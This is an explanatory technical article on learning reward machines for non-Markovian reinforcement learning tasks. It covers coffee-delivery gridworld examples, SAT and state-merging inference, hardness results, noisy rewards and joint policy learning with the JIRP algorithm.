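# Inferring a task's memory from demonstrations and reward traces

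## Tasks whose reward depends on what happened earlier

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard theory assumes that the reward for a step depends on that step alone, but many ordinary tasks break this assumption. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, mention a task in which eating earns a reward only if the diner washed their hands earlier and has kept them clean since. To handle such tasks, researchers give the agent a small memory, often a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that tracks the relevant part of the past and outputs rewards based on it. A designer who knows what the machine should track can write it by hand. Otherwise someone has to infer it from recorded behaviour, recorded rewards or answers to questions.

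The usual teaching example is coffee delivery in a small grid of offices. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 12 by 9 cells, in which the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the office after visiting the coffee machine, and 0 otherwise. If it starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and goes down twice into the office at (4, 4), it receives 1 on the last step. An agent that walks straight down from (4, 6) makes the same last step, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but receives 0 because it hasn't visited the coffee machine.

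### The environment and its rewards

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The environment state is what the agent observes now, which in the office grid is its position. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, which gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, coffee delivered on the fourth move is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, at the start.

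A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the last transition. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines a more general reward function $R$ over whole histories and treats the Markovian case as a restriction on it, where $R(\zeta\cdot(s,a)s') = R(\zeta'\cdot(s,a)s')$ for any two pasts $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$. The coffee task violates this condition at the office door, and a single violation makes a reward non-Markovian.

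A learner that ignores earlier events predictably does badly on these tasks. On the route above, the correct move at (4, 6) is left before the coffee and down after it, and a policy based only on position cannot do both. Gaon and Brafman describe a robot that should bring coffee only when someone has asked for it, but the state doesn't record past requests. Depending on how often requests come and the penalty for making coffee, the robot learns to make coffee always or never.

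### The coffee task as a reward machine

Reward machines use a coarser record than the agent's full history of positions, which would be enough to solve the problem but is impractical to remember. An event (the papers say atomic proposition) is a high-level fact that can hold at a step, such as "at the coffee machine". A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ returns the set of events that hold on a transition, called the transition's label. The office grid has eight events: coffee, mail, office, four marked places A to D, and decorations that break when stepped on. Eight events allow 256 possible labels, but only nine occur because each cell has at most one mark.

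An episode's label sequence is its labels in order, and a sequence is attainable if the environment can produce it. Parac and colleagues require that the labels preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Without a detector at the coffee machine, a trip there would produce the same labels as an equally long detour through unmarked cells, so no machine reading those labels could reward the two differently.

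A finite automaton is the simplest device that can keep the needed record. It has a finite set of states, a start state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts an input sequence if the sequence leaves it in an accepting state. A reward machine outputs a number at every step instead of accepting or rejecting the sequence at the end. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a simple form with a finite set $U$ of machine states, an initial state $u_0$, a set of terminal states, a transition function $\delta_u(u,\ell)$ that gives the next machine state on reading label $\ell$, and an output function $\delta_r(u,\ell)$ that gives the reward. This is a Mealy machine whose outputs are numbers. Some papers call the machine states nodes to distinguish them from the environment's states.

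The automaton for the coffee task has two working states. In $u_0$, the agent has no coffee and every label gives reward 0. The label "coffee" moves the automaton to $u_1$, a broken decoration ends the episode, and any other label, including "office", leaves the automaton in $u_0$. In $u_1$, the agent has coffee. The label "office" ends the episode with reward 1, a broken decoration ends it with reward 0, and no other label has any effect. The two routes from the start of this section go through the automaton as follows, with a dash for an empty label.

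| Route | Labels in order | Machine state after each label | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via the coffee machine | –, coffee, –, –, office | $u_0$, $u_1$, $u_1$, $u_1$, end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Straight down | –, –, office | $u_0$, $u_0$, $u_0$ | 0, 0, 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by regular properties, meaning properties that a finite automaton can check. These include orderings, loops and prohibitions. A machine with three states can reward every third coffee, but no reward machine can give a reward proportional to the number of coffees so far unless episodes have a maximum length, because the count can grow without limit. A reward machine's outputs are also fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses a mining task in which the price of ore varies with its purity and with the market.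 An ordinary machine can give a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but it cannot express the variation around those prices.

### Making the reward Markovian again

Once the machine is in hand, the agent can treat its machine state as part of what it observes. The product MDP is the environment whose states are pairs $\langle s,u\rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. For working machine states, its transitions and rewards are

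$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle\mid\langle s,u\rangle,a)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } u'=\delta_u(u,L(s,a,s'))\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$r'(\langle s,u\rangle,a,\langle s',u'\rangle)=\delta_r(u,L(s,a,s')).$$

The environment moves as it did before, and the label updates the machine state deterministically. The puzzling step into the office is now two different steps, with reward 0 from $\langle(4,5),u_0\rangle$ and reward 1 from $\langle(4,5),u_1\rangle$, so the current pair and the move together determine the reward. The state space doubles from 108 cells to 216 pairs, not counting ended episodes.

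Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy on the product earns the same expected return as in the original task. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, prove a matching equality and conclude that the agent can act optimally with no more memory than the machine holds. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore run on the pairs. The agent never observes $u$ directly, but it can compute $u$ from its own history if the machine and the labels are right.

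These tasks often need very little extra memory. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) gives the example of rewarding an agent only the first time it achieves a goal, which requires at most one additional bit.

### When two histories need different memory

Two label sequences, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, need different machine states if some continuation can follow both and earns different rewards after $\sigma$ than after $\sigma'$. This is the idea of the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957, which concerns automata that accept or reject. Sequences that no continuation separates belong to the same class. A finite automaton for the task exists exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest one has one state per class. The argument also applies to machines that output rewards, as long as any label can follow any other.

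In the coffee task, the continuation "office" earns a reward of 0 after an empty history and 1 after "coffee", so those two histories need separate states. "Coffee" and "coffee, then mail" can share a state because any continuation earns the same reward after either. A finished delivery and a broken decoration can also share a state, since no further reward follows either one. The minimal machine therefore has three states: no coffee, coffee, and over. Parac and colleagues use separate states for success and failure, but their agent observes whether an episode ended in success in addition to the reward.

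In *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021) use the criterion to learn machines with outputs. They call two states apart if some input sequence, defined from both, gives different outputs. That sequence is called the witness. If two histories are apart in the recorded data, they must lead to different states of the hidden machine. If the data contain no witness, the histories may still lead to different states, because the sequence that would separate them may not have been tried. A record with correct labels and noise-free rewards can therefore prove that a distinction is needed, but not that it is unnecessary.

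The memory needed to predict rewards also depends on the environment. Suppose the only corridor to the office led past the coffee machine. Every attainable sequence that reached the office would then already contain "coffee", and a machine with a single working state would predict every reward correctly. Xu and colleagues note that, more generally, several machines can encode the same reward function while differing on label sequences that cannot occur in the environment.

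### Progress through a task and hidden facts about the world

In the coffee task, the agent sees everything relevant about the world, and memory records how far it has got in the task. An agent can also need memory because it cannot see everything relevant, and inferring that kind of memory calls for different evidence. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cookie hunt. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of two others, and the agent can see only the room it is in. Eating the cookie always gives a reward of 1 and everything else always gives 0, so a one-state machine predicts every reward. But that machine is useless for finding cookies, because it does not store which room the agent has already checked.

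For such cases they call a reward machine perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. The perfect machine for the cookie hunt has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. An agent that always checks the blue room first can act optimally with three states.

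The memory a task needs may leave little or no trace in its rewards, as experiments with neural memories also suggest. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find an invisible path on a grid where each false step sends the agent back to the start. Agents with one memory architecture, RetNet, succeeded in 16% of test episodes when they were rewarded only for success. Their success rate rose to 75% when they were also rewarded for forward progress along the path, which is what they had to remember. With equally frequent rewards for stepping back onto known tiles instead, the rate was 7%, so frequency alone cannot explain the gain. Rewarding progress also helps an agent find its way, and the experiment does not fully separate that effect from better remembering.

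The boundary between the two reasons depends partly on what the designer includes in the environment state. An unserved coffee order is a fact about the world, but if the state omits it, the reward depends on the past. A workable test is whether the same transition can give different rewards after different histories. If it can, rewards are evidence about the missing memory. If history changes only what is likely to happen later, the learner must also predict observations. History can also affect the environment's transitions, and researchers model such cases with a related model, the regular decision process. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) describes reward machines as confining the dependence on history to the reward.

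### What is unknown, and what there is to learn from

A method may start without knowing the relevant events, the number of machine states, the transitions between them, or the reward values, but few start with all four unknown. Xu and colleagues assume known labels and visible rewards, and infer the rest. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) also assume known labels but do without rewards in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), the same group also treats the labelling function as unknown. They infer labels and transitions together and leave the reward values to a separate step.

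Two of the three main kinds of data are reward traces and demonstrations. A reward trace is a sequence of labels with the reward received at each step. If the same continuation leads to different rewards after two histories, the machine must distinguish those histories. A demonstration records an expert's states and actions but no rewards, so its evidence is indirect. If the expert goes left at (4, 6) after one history and down after another, the two histories must have led to different machine states. The method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) recovered exactly the right machine for the basic coffee task from demonstrations.

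Queries let the learner choose what to find out. Rens and Raskin use membership queries, in which the learner asks what rewards a given sequence earns, and equivalence queries, in which it asks whether a proposed machine is correct and gets a counterexample if it is not. A person who cannot assign numbers to outcomes may still be able to compare them, and *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) uses such comparisons.

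For someone with a real task, the choices come roughly in this order:

1. Check whether the reward needs memory. If rewards are noise-free, one transition that appears in the record with two different rewards settles the matter. If they are noisy, a single discrepancy proves nothing. If no such transition appears but the agent cannot see everything that matters, look for hidden facts instead.
2. Choose the events, and test the detectors. An omitted event can put the true machine out of reach, while each additional one enlarges the set of machines to search.
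3. Settle what data to collect. Demonstrations may be all there is when nobody can write down a reward. Queries usually require an environment that the agent can reset, as Rens and Raskin assume.
4. Set an upper limit on the number of machine states before fitting anything. With three states and the nine labels of the office grid there are already $3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion, possible transition tables.
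5. Decide whether to fit the machine once, from a fixed record, or to revise it while the agent learns its policy and runs into new counterexamples.
6. Before relying on the result, look for other machines that fit the same data and find a continuation on which they disagree. If the environment can produce that continuation, run it.

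## Fitting the smallest machine to recorded rewards

Given a fixed set of reward traces with correct labels, the learner has to find a reward machine consistent with them, meaning one that outputs exactly the recorded rewards when it reads the recorded labels. Many machines are usually consistent, so Xu and colleagues look for one with the fewest states. They call this task passive learning because the learner cannot ask for more information.

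The first step is to check whether the task needs memory at all. If rewards are noise-free, two different rewards recorded for the same transition prove that it does. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, call this a reward conflict. The absence of conflicts is much weaker evidence that the task doesn't need memory. In their version of the coffee task, the shortest route to the office passes over the coffee machine, so an agent that takes this route may never produce a conflict. They made the agent act at random 20% of the time, instead of the usual 10%, until the first conflict appeared.

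Running the same check on labels shows whether a one-state machine fits the record, which it does exactly when each label always comes with the same reward. For example, a building may have two doors labeled "office", of which only the east one gives a reward. The label then has conflicting rewards, although no single transition does. This reward is Markovian, so the right fix is to give each door its own label. Searching for a larger machine would instead add spurious memory of earlier events that happen to predict which door the agent used.

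### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Two traces from the coffee task, with their empty labels removed, are "office" with reward 0 and "coffee, office" with rewards 0 and 1. The label "office" has reward 0 in the first trace and reward 1 in the second, so a machine with one state cannot fit both.

A prefix tree has one state for each distinct beginning of a trace. Here the four states are the root, a state after "office", a state after "coffee", and a state after "coffee, office". Each branch carries its recorded reward. The tree reproduces the record perfectly but makes no prediction about any other sequence.

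To get predictions, Xu and colleagues adapt the standard algorithm RPNI (Regular Positive Negative Inference). The algorithm merges two states of the tree, and if the merged state has two successors for the same label, it merges those as well. It keeps the result if the machine still fits the record. Otherwise, it undoes these merges and tries another pair. The running time is polynomial in the number of recorded symbols, but the final machine may not have the fewest possible states.

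In the example, the root cannot merge with the state after "coffee", because the merged state would have to output both 0 and 1 on "office". The state after "office" has no outgoing branches, so it can merge with either state, and the resulting machine depends on which merge is tried first. Merging it with the root gives a machine that keeps track of coffee. Merging it with the state after "coffee" gives a machine that changes state on any first label and so only counts steps.

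The merged machine also lacks some transitions, since no recorded trace shows what happens after "coffee, coffee". Xu and colleagues send every missing transition to an extra sink state with an arbitrary fixed output. In the coffee task, the inferred machine would then predict no reward for a delivery by an agent that had visited the coffee machine twice. The simplest algorithm in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (Giantamidis and Tripakis, 2016) fills the gaps with self-loops, so an unrecorded label leaves the state unchanged. The self-loop happens to be correct for the second coffee, but the data don't support either choice.

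### Searching for a machine with a solver

Exact methods use a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The learner writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some machine with $n$ states fits the record. It starts with $n=1$ and adds a state each time no machine fits, so the first machine it finds has the fewest possible states.

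*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* writes out a version of this encoding that extends the one by Xu and colleagues. It uses three kinds of variable:

- $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true if label $\ell$ takes the machine from state $p$ to state $q$.
- $o_{v,\ell}$ is the reward that the machine outputs in state $v$ on label $\ell$.
- $x_{\lambda,v}$ is true if the machine is in state $v$ after the label sequence $\lambda$.

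Let $V$ be the set of the $n$ machine states, with state 1 as the start. Let $\mathrm{Pref}(X)$ be the set of all prefixes of the traces $X$, each with its rewards, and write $\epsilon$ for the empty sequence. For noise-free rewards the formula joins four constraints:

$$x_{\epsilon,1}\wedge\bigwedge_{v\neq 1}\neg x_{\epsilon,v}\tag{1}$$

$$\bigwedge_{p\in V}\bigwedge_{\ell}\Big[\bigvee_{q\in V} d_{p,\ell,q}\;\wedge\bigwedge_{q\neq q'}(\neg d_{p,\ell,q}\vee\neg d_{p,\ell,q'})\Big]\tag{2}$$

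$$\bigwedge_{(\lambda\ell,\,\rho r)\in\mathrm{Pref}(X)}\;\bigwedge_{p,q\in V}(x_{\lambda,p}\wedge d_{p,\ell,q})\rightarrow x_{\lambda\ell,q}\tag{3}$$

$$\bigwedge_{(\lambda\ell,\,\rho r)\in\mathrm{Pref}(X)}\;\bigwedge_{v\in V}x_{\lambda,v}\rightarrow o_{v,\ell}=r\tag{4}$$

Constraint (1) puts the machine in its start state before it reads anything. Constraint (2) gives every state exactly one successor for each label. Constraint (3) makes the machine follow its own transitions along each trace, and constraint (4) makes it output the recorded reward $r$ at each step. Because $o_{v,\ell}$ is a number, the formula as written needs a solver that handles arithmetic. A plain SAT solver works too if each $o_{v,\ell}$ becomes a set of true-or-false variables, one per recorded reward value.

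The two coffee traces are short enough to solve by hand. With $n=1$, the machine is always in state 1, so constraint (4) requires both $o_{1,\text{office}}=0$ and $o_{1,\text{office}}=1$, which is impossible. With $n=2$, the trace "office" requires $o_{1,\text{office}}=0$. After "coffee" the machine must output 1 on "office", so it cannot still be in state 1, and $d_{1,\text{coffee},2}$ must be true.

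The record leaves the other three transitions open: "office" from state 1, and both labels from state 2. Eight transition tables therefore fit, and they include the two machines from the merging example. The machine that remembers coffee stays in state 1 on "office". The step counter moves to state 2 on any label and stays there. An agent can separate them by entering the office without coffee, leaving, and entering again:

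| Labels | Recorded rewards | Machine that remembers coffee | Step counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee, office | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| office, office | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Adding "office, office" to the record makes $d_{1,\text{office},1}$ true and eliminates four of the eight tables. The remaining four differ only in what happens after the agent has coffee.

Preprocessing can destroy this evidence. Before fitting, Parac and colleagues remove empty labels and then collapse consecutive identical labels into one. "Office, office" would become "office" and no longer rule out the step counter, although a trace such as "mail, office" still would. Collapsing labels keeps traces short, but it is only safe if repeating an event never matters, so a task that rewards every third coffee would become impossible to learn.

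### Why the fewest states

The prefix tree fits every recorded trace but predicts nothing else, so consistency alone isn't enough. Requiring few states forces different histories to share a state, which lets the machine make predictions beyond the record. Xu and colleagues describe this preference for fewer states as a form of Occam's razor. A firmer justification is that the true machine is consistent with every correct trace, so the smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. As correct traces accumulate, the smallest machine's number of states never falls, and it stops growing at or below the true number.

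This argument depends on correct labels and rewards, because a single wrong entry can force extra states that no later data will remove. Choosing the smallest machine also leaves out every distinction the data doesn't support, so the machine may lack memory the task needs. Hyde and Santos saw this in a task where the agent had to bring both coffee and mail to the office. Tracking the two items in either order takes four working states, but over ten trials their learned machines had about 3.2 on average, because some agents settled on one order and never needed the other. Those agents still performed optimally, but their machines would poorly describe the task for an agent that picked up the items in the other order.

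The rule also doesn't pick out a single machine, as the eight tables show. Giantamidis and Tripakis call a machine "smallest" if it has the fewest states among all machines that fit the data, and "minimal" if it has the fewest among machines that behave identically. Most papers on reward machines use "minimal" for both. Preferring the smallest machine can fail outright when the agent cannot see everything relevant, as it does in the cookie hunt.

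### How hard the search is

Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. The same holds for reward machines. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) reviews a later proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. Zhang's proof starts from graph colouring, the problem of colouring points so that any two linked points have different colours.

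The proof carries over to reward traces by giving each point and each link of the graph its own label. For a link between points A and B, the record contains "A, link" with rewards 0 and 1, and "B, link" with rewards 0 and 0. The machine must be in different states after A and after B, so its states act as colours for the points. A machine with $K$ states fits the record exactly when $K$ colours are enough for the graph, and deciding this is NP-complete even for three colours.

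Finding even a nearly smallest machine is computationally hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993) prove in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent automaton with fewer than $opt^k$ states for any constant $k$, where $opt$ is the number of states in the smallest consistent automaton. They also report Dana Angluin's proof that deciding whether even two states are enough is NP-hard.

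Reward traces contain more information than the examples in these classical results, because they give an output after every step rather than only at the end. Dumitru and colleagues show that the extra information doesn't help in the worst case. Finding the smallest machine is still NP-complete, even when the record is one long run with two possible labels and two possible outputs. With several runs, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a polynomial factor of the smallest size unless P = NP. Whether a single run allows a good approximation is still open.

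Real records are rarely built to be difficult, and a solver can often handle a machine with a few states. But if a fast merging algorithm returns nine states, the task may still need fewer. Only a proof that eight states cannot fit the record would show that it needs nine, and the exact search provides that proof when it fails at $n=8$.

### When the record is good enough

The hardness results are for the general problem, in which the record may be badly incomplete. If the record covers every possible sequence up to some length, an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time. The office grid has eight non-empty labels, so covering every sequence of one to three labels takes 584 sequences. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if a small fraction of the sequences is missing.

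A characteristic sample is a much smaller set of examples that still lets a particular algorithm recover a particular machine. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) stresses that the algorithm must still find the right machine when more correct examples are added, so that the recovery is not due to luck.

Giantamidis and Tripakis describe how to build the record for a machine with outputs. They start with the shortest sequence that reaches each state of the true machine and extend each one by every possible label, so that the record covers every transition. Where two of the resulting sequences must not end in the same state, the method adds to both the shortest continuation that gives different outputs.

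For the coffee task with only the labels "coffee" and "office", the shortest sequences are the empty one and "coffee", and the continuation that separates the two states is "office". Adapted to a reward machine, the recipe gives three traces:

- "coffee, office" with rewards 0 and 1
- "office, office" with rewards 0 and 0
- "coffee, coffee, office" with rewards 0, 0 and 1

Together they fix every transition and output of the two-state machine up to the delivery, which ends the episode. The two traces at the start of the example included neither repeated visit, and the eight tables disagreed on exactly those visits. With all eight non-empty labels, 15 short traces are enough, provided the record shows when an episode ends.

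Of the three algorithms that Giantamidis and Tripakis develop, only the most advanced has this guarantee. Checking whether a record contains the characteristic sample also requires knowing the true machine, so characteristic samples are more useful for planning data collection than for certifying a result. The environment may also be unable to produce the necessary sequences. Parac and colleagues warn of a related bias in traces from a learning agent, which may reach the goal by only one path and never record the failures and detours that reveal intermediate states.

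### Noisy reward values

Constraint (4) breaks down if rewards are noisy, because an ordinary machine's outputs are fixed. Even if no label sequence occurs twice, a machine that has to match every decimal will keep adding states to fit the noise. A stochastic reward machine replaces each fixed reward with a probability distribution on a bounded interval. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* assumes that the learner knows a bound $\epsilon_c$ on the noise, and relaxes constraint (4) to

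$$x_{\lambda,v}\rightarrow|o_{v,\ell}-r|\leq\epsilon_c,$$

where $o_{v,\ell}$ is now the mean reward.

This tolerance makes small differences between rewards harder to detect. In the mining task, selling gold or platinum gives a reward only if the agent found equipment first. The reward is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2 for one metal and between 0.9 and 1.3 for the other, so $\epsilon_c=0.2$. The learner must distinguish the metals only after it sees a sale of each with rewards that differ by more than 0.4. A random pair of such sales has a 1 in 32 chance of differing this much, so early machines will often treat gold and platinum as the same. The method also assumes that if two true reward distributions fit inside one interval of width $2\epsilon_c$, they have the same mean, because no amount of data would force the learner to separate them.

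The algorithm revises its machine whenever a new trace contradicts it. It first tries to shift the output means without changing the transitions, and solves the full constraint problem only if that fails. It then re-estimates each mean as the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards seen on that transition. This last step matters because the constraints can allow a wide range of means. In one of the paper's examples, one reward varies between 10 and 100, so the noise bound is 45. The constraints then accept almost any mean from −44 to 45 for another reward that varies only between 0 and 1.

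The experiments compared this algorithm with two alternatives in ten independent runs each, while the agent was learning a policy. The first was the noise-free method of Xu and colleagues. The second replayed every contradicting trace several times, averaged the rewards, and then applied the noise-free method. In the mining task, which ran for three million steps with 20 replays per trace, the new algorithm reached the best policy sooner than averaging did. The noise-free method timed out while inferring larger and larger machines.

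In a farming task where the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell in order, the condition of the field changed at random, so the same sequence rarely occurred twice. The averaging method got stuck trying to collect just five samples per trace, and the noise-free method timed out again. Only the new algorithm learned the best policy. All three did equally well when the rewards had no noise, so allowing for noise does little harm when there is none. Both tasks are small, and the learner was given the noise bound in advance. The method also assumes that the labels are correct. Parac and colleagues handle uncertain labels by sampling several plausible label sequences from each noisy trace and fitting a machine to those.

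### Fitting a machine without given events

All the methods so far need someone to supply the labels. Hyde and Santos work directly from states, actions and rewards, and set up the search as an integer linear program, an optimization problem with whole-number variables and linear constraints. For each step $n$ of each trace $m$, a variable $O_{m,n,i,j}$ is 1 if the machine moves from state $i$ to state $j$ at that step, and 0 otherwise. The constraints are similar to those in the SAT encoding. Each trace starts in machine state 1, each step begins in the state where the last one ended, and the same environment transition from the same machine state must always lead to the same next machine state and the same reward.

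The search begins with two machine states and adds one whenever the program has no solution. Among solutions of the same size, it picks one with the fewest triggers, meaning environment transitions that change the machine state. The same rule, if applied to labels, would pick the machine that remembers coffee over the one that counts steps, because remembering coffee takes one trigger and counting steps takes two.

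Without labels, more than one smallest machine can fit the recorded rewards. In the office example, one route goes straight down and the other goes via the coffee machine. A single trigger explains their different rewards, but it could be either the step into the coffee cell or the step back out. Only a trace that leaves the coffee cell in another direction can distinguish the two. Both triggers are also specific to this map, so neither would work in a building with the coffee machine elsewhere.

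Hyde and Santos tested the method on four office tasks with ten trials each, adding a trace to the record only when it contradicted the current machine. The agents performed optimally in all four, but the solving time rose steeply:

| Task | Machine states learned | Traces kept | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 | about 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliver mail | 2 | about 8 | 0.6 seconds |
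| Deliver coffee and mail | about 3.2 | about 39 | 4,200 seconds |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 4 | about 44 | 12,000 seconds |

Intermediate rewards made the search much easier. They distinguish histories that the program would otherwise have to tell apart using the final reward alone. In a task of cooking, eating and leaving, the method needed about 6 traces and 4 seconds when each action had its own reward, but about 22 traces and 1,103 seconds when the agent received the same total only at the end. A harder version with washing up took 154 seconds with intermediate rewards, and without them the search found no stable solution in 100,000 seconds.

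To save time, Hyde and Santos also ruled out machines that return to a state after leaving it, so a patrol that repeats forever needs new states for every lap. The method requires discrete states and actions, and rewards without noise.

### Task automata from hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between unseen states and produces a visible observation at each step. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to the product MDP. The agent sees its position and whether it has received a reward, while the state of the task automaton is hidden. The automata accept or reject, so the reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

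One method first estimates how the agent moves around the environment under random actions. It then makes one copy of this transition model for each suspected automaton state and adds a tiny probability of jumping between copies. The Baum–Welch algorithm repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded observations more likely, and so learns where the real jumps occur. The user has to guess the number of automaton states, but a guess that is too high only produces duplicate states, which are easy to spot.

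A second step, called Cone Lumping, extracts the automaton. Because the automaton is deterministic, all transitions that leave the same product state with the same label must lead to the same automaton state, so the method merges their targets. Finally, it tries deleting each label in turn and keeps the deletion if the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded sequence correctly.

Abate and colleagues tested the method on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells and automata of up to five states, averaging three runs. With a four-state automaton, it finished sooner on a 4 by 4 grid than an older SAT-based algorithm did on a 3 by 3 grid. With five states, the older algorithm ran out of time after 150,000 seconds on the smallest grid. This is weak evidence against SAT methods in general, because the comparison covers a single implementation. Code from five other projects failed to learn even the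 smallest task. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues, by contrast, that hidden Markov models and similar reductions make the problem require more computation, and favours classical state merging.

Baum–Welch can also stop at a local optimum, so unlike an exact search, it cannot rule out a smaller automaton. Deleting labels risks losing part of the intended task. If the only corridor to the office leads past the coffee machine, the method will delete the label "coffee" even if the person who set the task wanted coffee.

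## Learning the machine and the policy at the same time

The traces used to fit a machine usually come from the agent that needs it. An untrained agent rarely completes the task, so its first traces support only a crude machine. Joint methods therefore alternate between learning a policy with the current machine and refitting the machine when new experience contradicts it.

### The loop step by step

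Xu and colleagues call their method JIRP, for joint inference of reward machines and policies. The agent starts with an arbitrary hypothesis machine, an empty record $X$, and a table of values $q_u(s,a)$ for each machine state $u$. Each value estimates the discounted reward still to come if the agent takes action $a$ in environment state $s$ while the machine is in state $u$. The agent then repeats these steps:

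1. It usually takes the action with the highest value for the current pair of states. With a small probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random action instead.
2. It observes the reward, the new environment state $s'$ and the label $\ell$, and the label moves the hypothesis machine to its next state.
3. It updates the values for every machine state, including those the machine is not in.
4. When the episode ends, it compares the recorded rewards with the hypothesis machine's outputs on the same labels. If they match, it keeps the machine and starts another episode.
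5. If they differ, the trace is a counterexample. The agent adds it to $X$, finds a smallest machine consistent with $X$ (by SAT search, for example), and resets the values.

The update in step 3 is

$$q_u(s,a)\leftarrow q_u(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r_u+\gamma\max_{a'}q_{u'}(s',a')-q_u(s,a)\Big],\qquad u'=\delta_u(u,\ell),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. For the current machine state, $r_u$ is the observed reward. For the others, it is the hypothesis machine's output $\delta_r(u,\ell)$. A single move in the office grid therefore improves the estimates both with and without coffee.

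The coffee task shows how the machine develops. Suppose that the only labels are "coffee" and "office", with empty labels left out, and that the first hypothesis always outputs 0. One possible run is:

| Machine in use | Trace that contradicts it | Predicted rewards | Actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, always 0 | coffee, office | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| One state, 1 for every office visit | office | 1 | 0 |
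| Step counter | office, office | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The second machine is the smallest one that fits the record $X$, although it looks like a step backwards. $X$ contains only counterexamples, so the agent never stored the earlier office visits that earned nothing, which agreed with the first machine. The second machine predicts a reward for every office visit, so the agent goes straight to the office and soon discovers the mistake. After the third counterexample, every two-state machine that fits the record tracks whether the agent has coffee.

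Refitting after every counterexample takes a lot of computation, so Xu and colleagues also describe a version that collects counterexamples and refits at most once every $N$ episodes. Two machine states are equivalent if the machines, started from those states, output the same rewards on every label sequence. Equivalent states have the same optimal values, so after a refit the agent can copy the old estimates for those states to the new machine. Suppose the step counter and its replacement both stay in their second state once they reach it, and give the same rewards there. The agent then keeps what it has learned about walking to the office with coffee, and relearns only the part before the coffee.

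### What the convergence theorem requires

Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Let $|M|$ be the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of states in the true reward machine. The theorem requires episodes of at least

$$2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1)-1$$

steps. It also assumes a finite environment, correct labels, noise-free rewards that some reward machine can encode, exploration that never stops, and a search that always returns a smallest consistent machine.

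The proof first shows that the agent refits only finitely many times. Each hypothesis is a smallest machine consistent with the traces so far, so it has no more states than the true machine, and only finitely many machines of that size exist. Each new hypothesis also differs from all earlier ones, because it fits the traces that contradicted them.

The last hypothesis agrees with the true machine on every attainable label sequence. If they disagreed on one, they would also disagree on a sequence short enough to fit in one episode. Random actions would eventually produce that sequence and force another refit, so the hypothesis would not have been the last. Once the machine stops changing, the agent is doing ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP, and Q-learning converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

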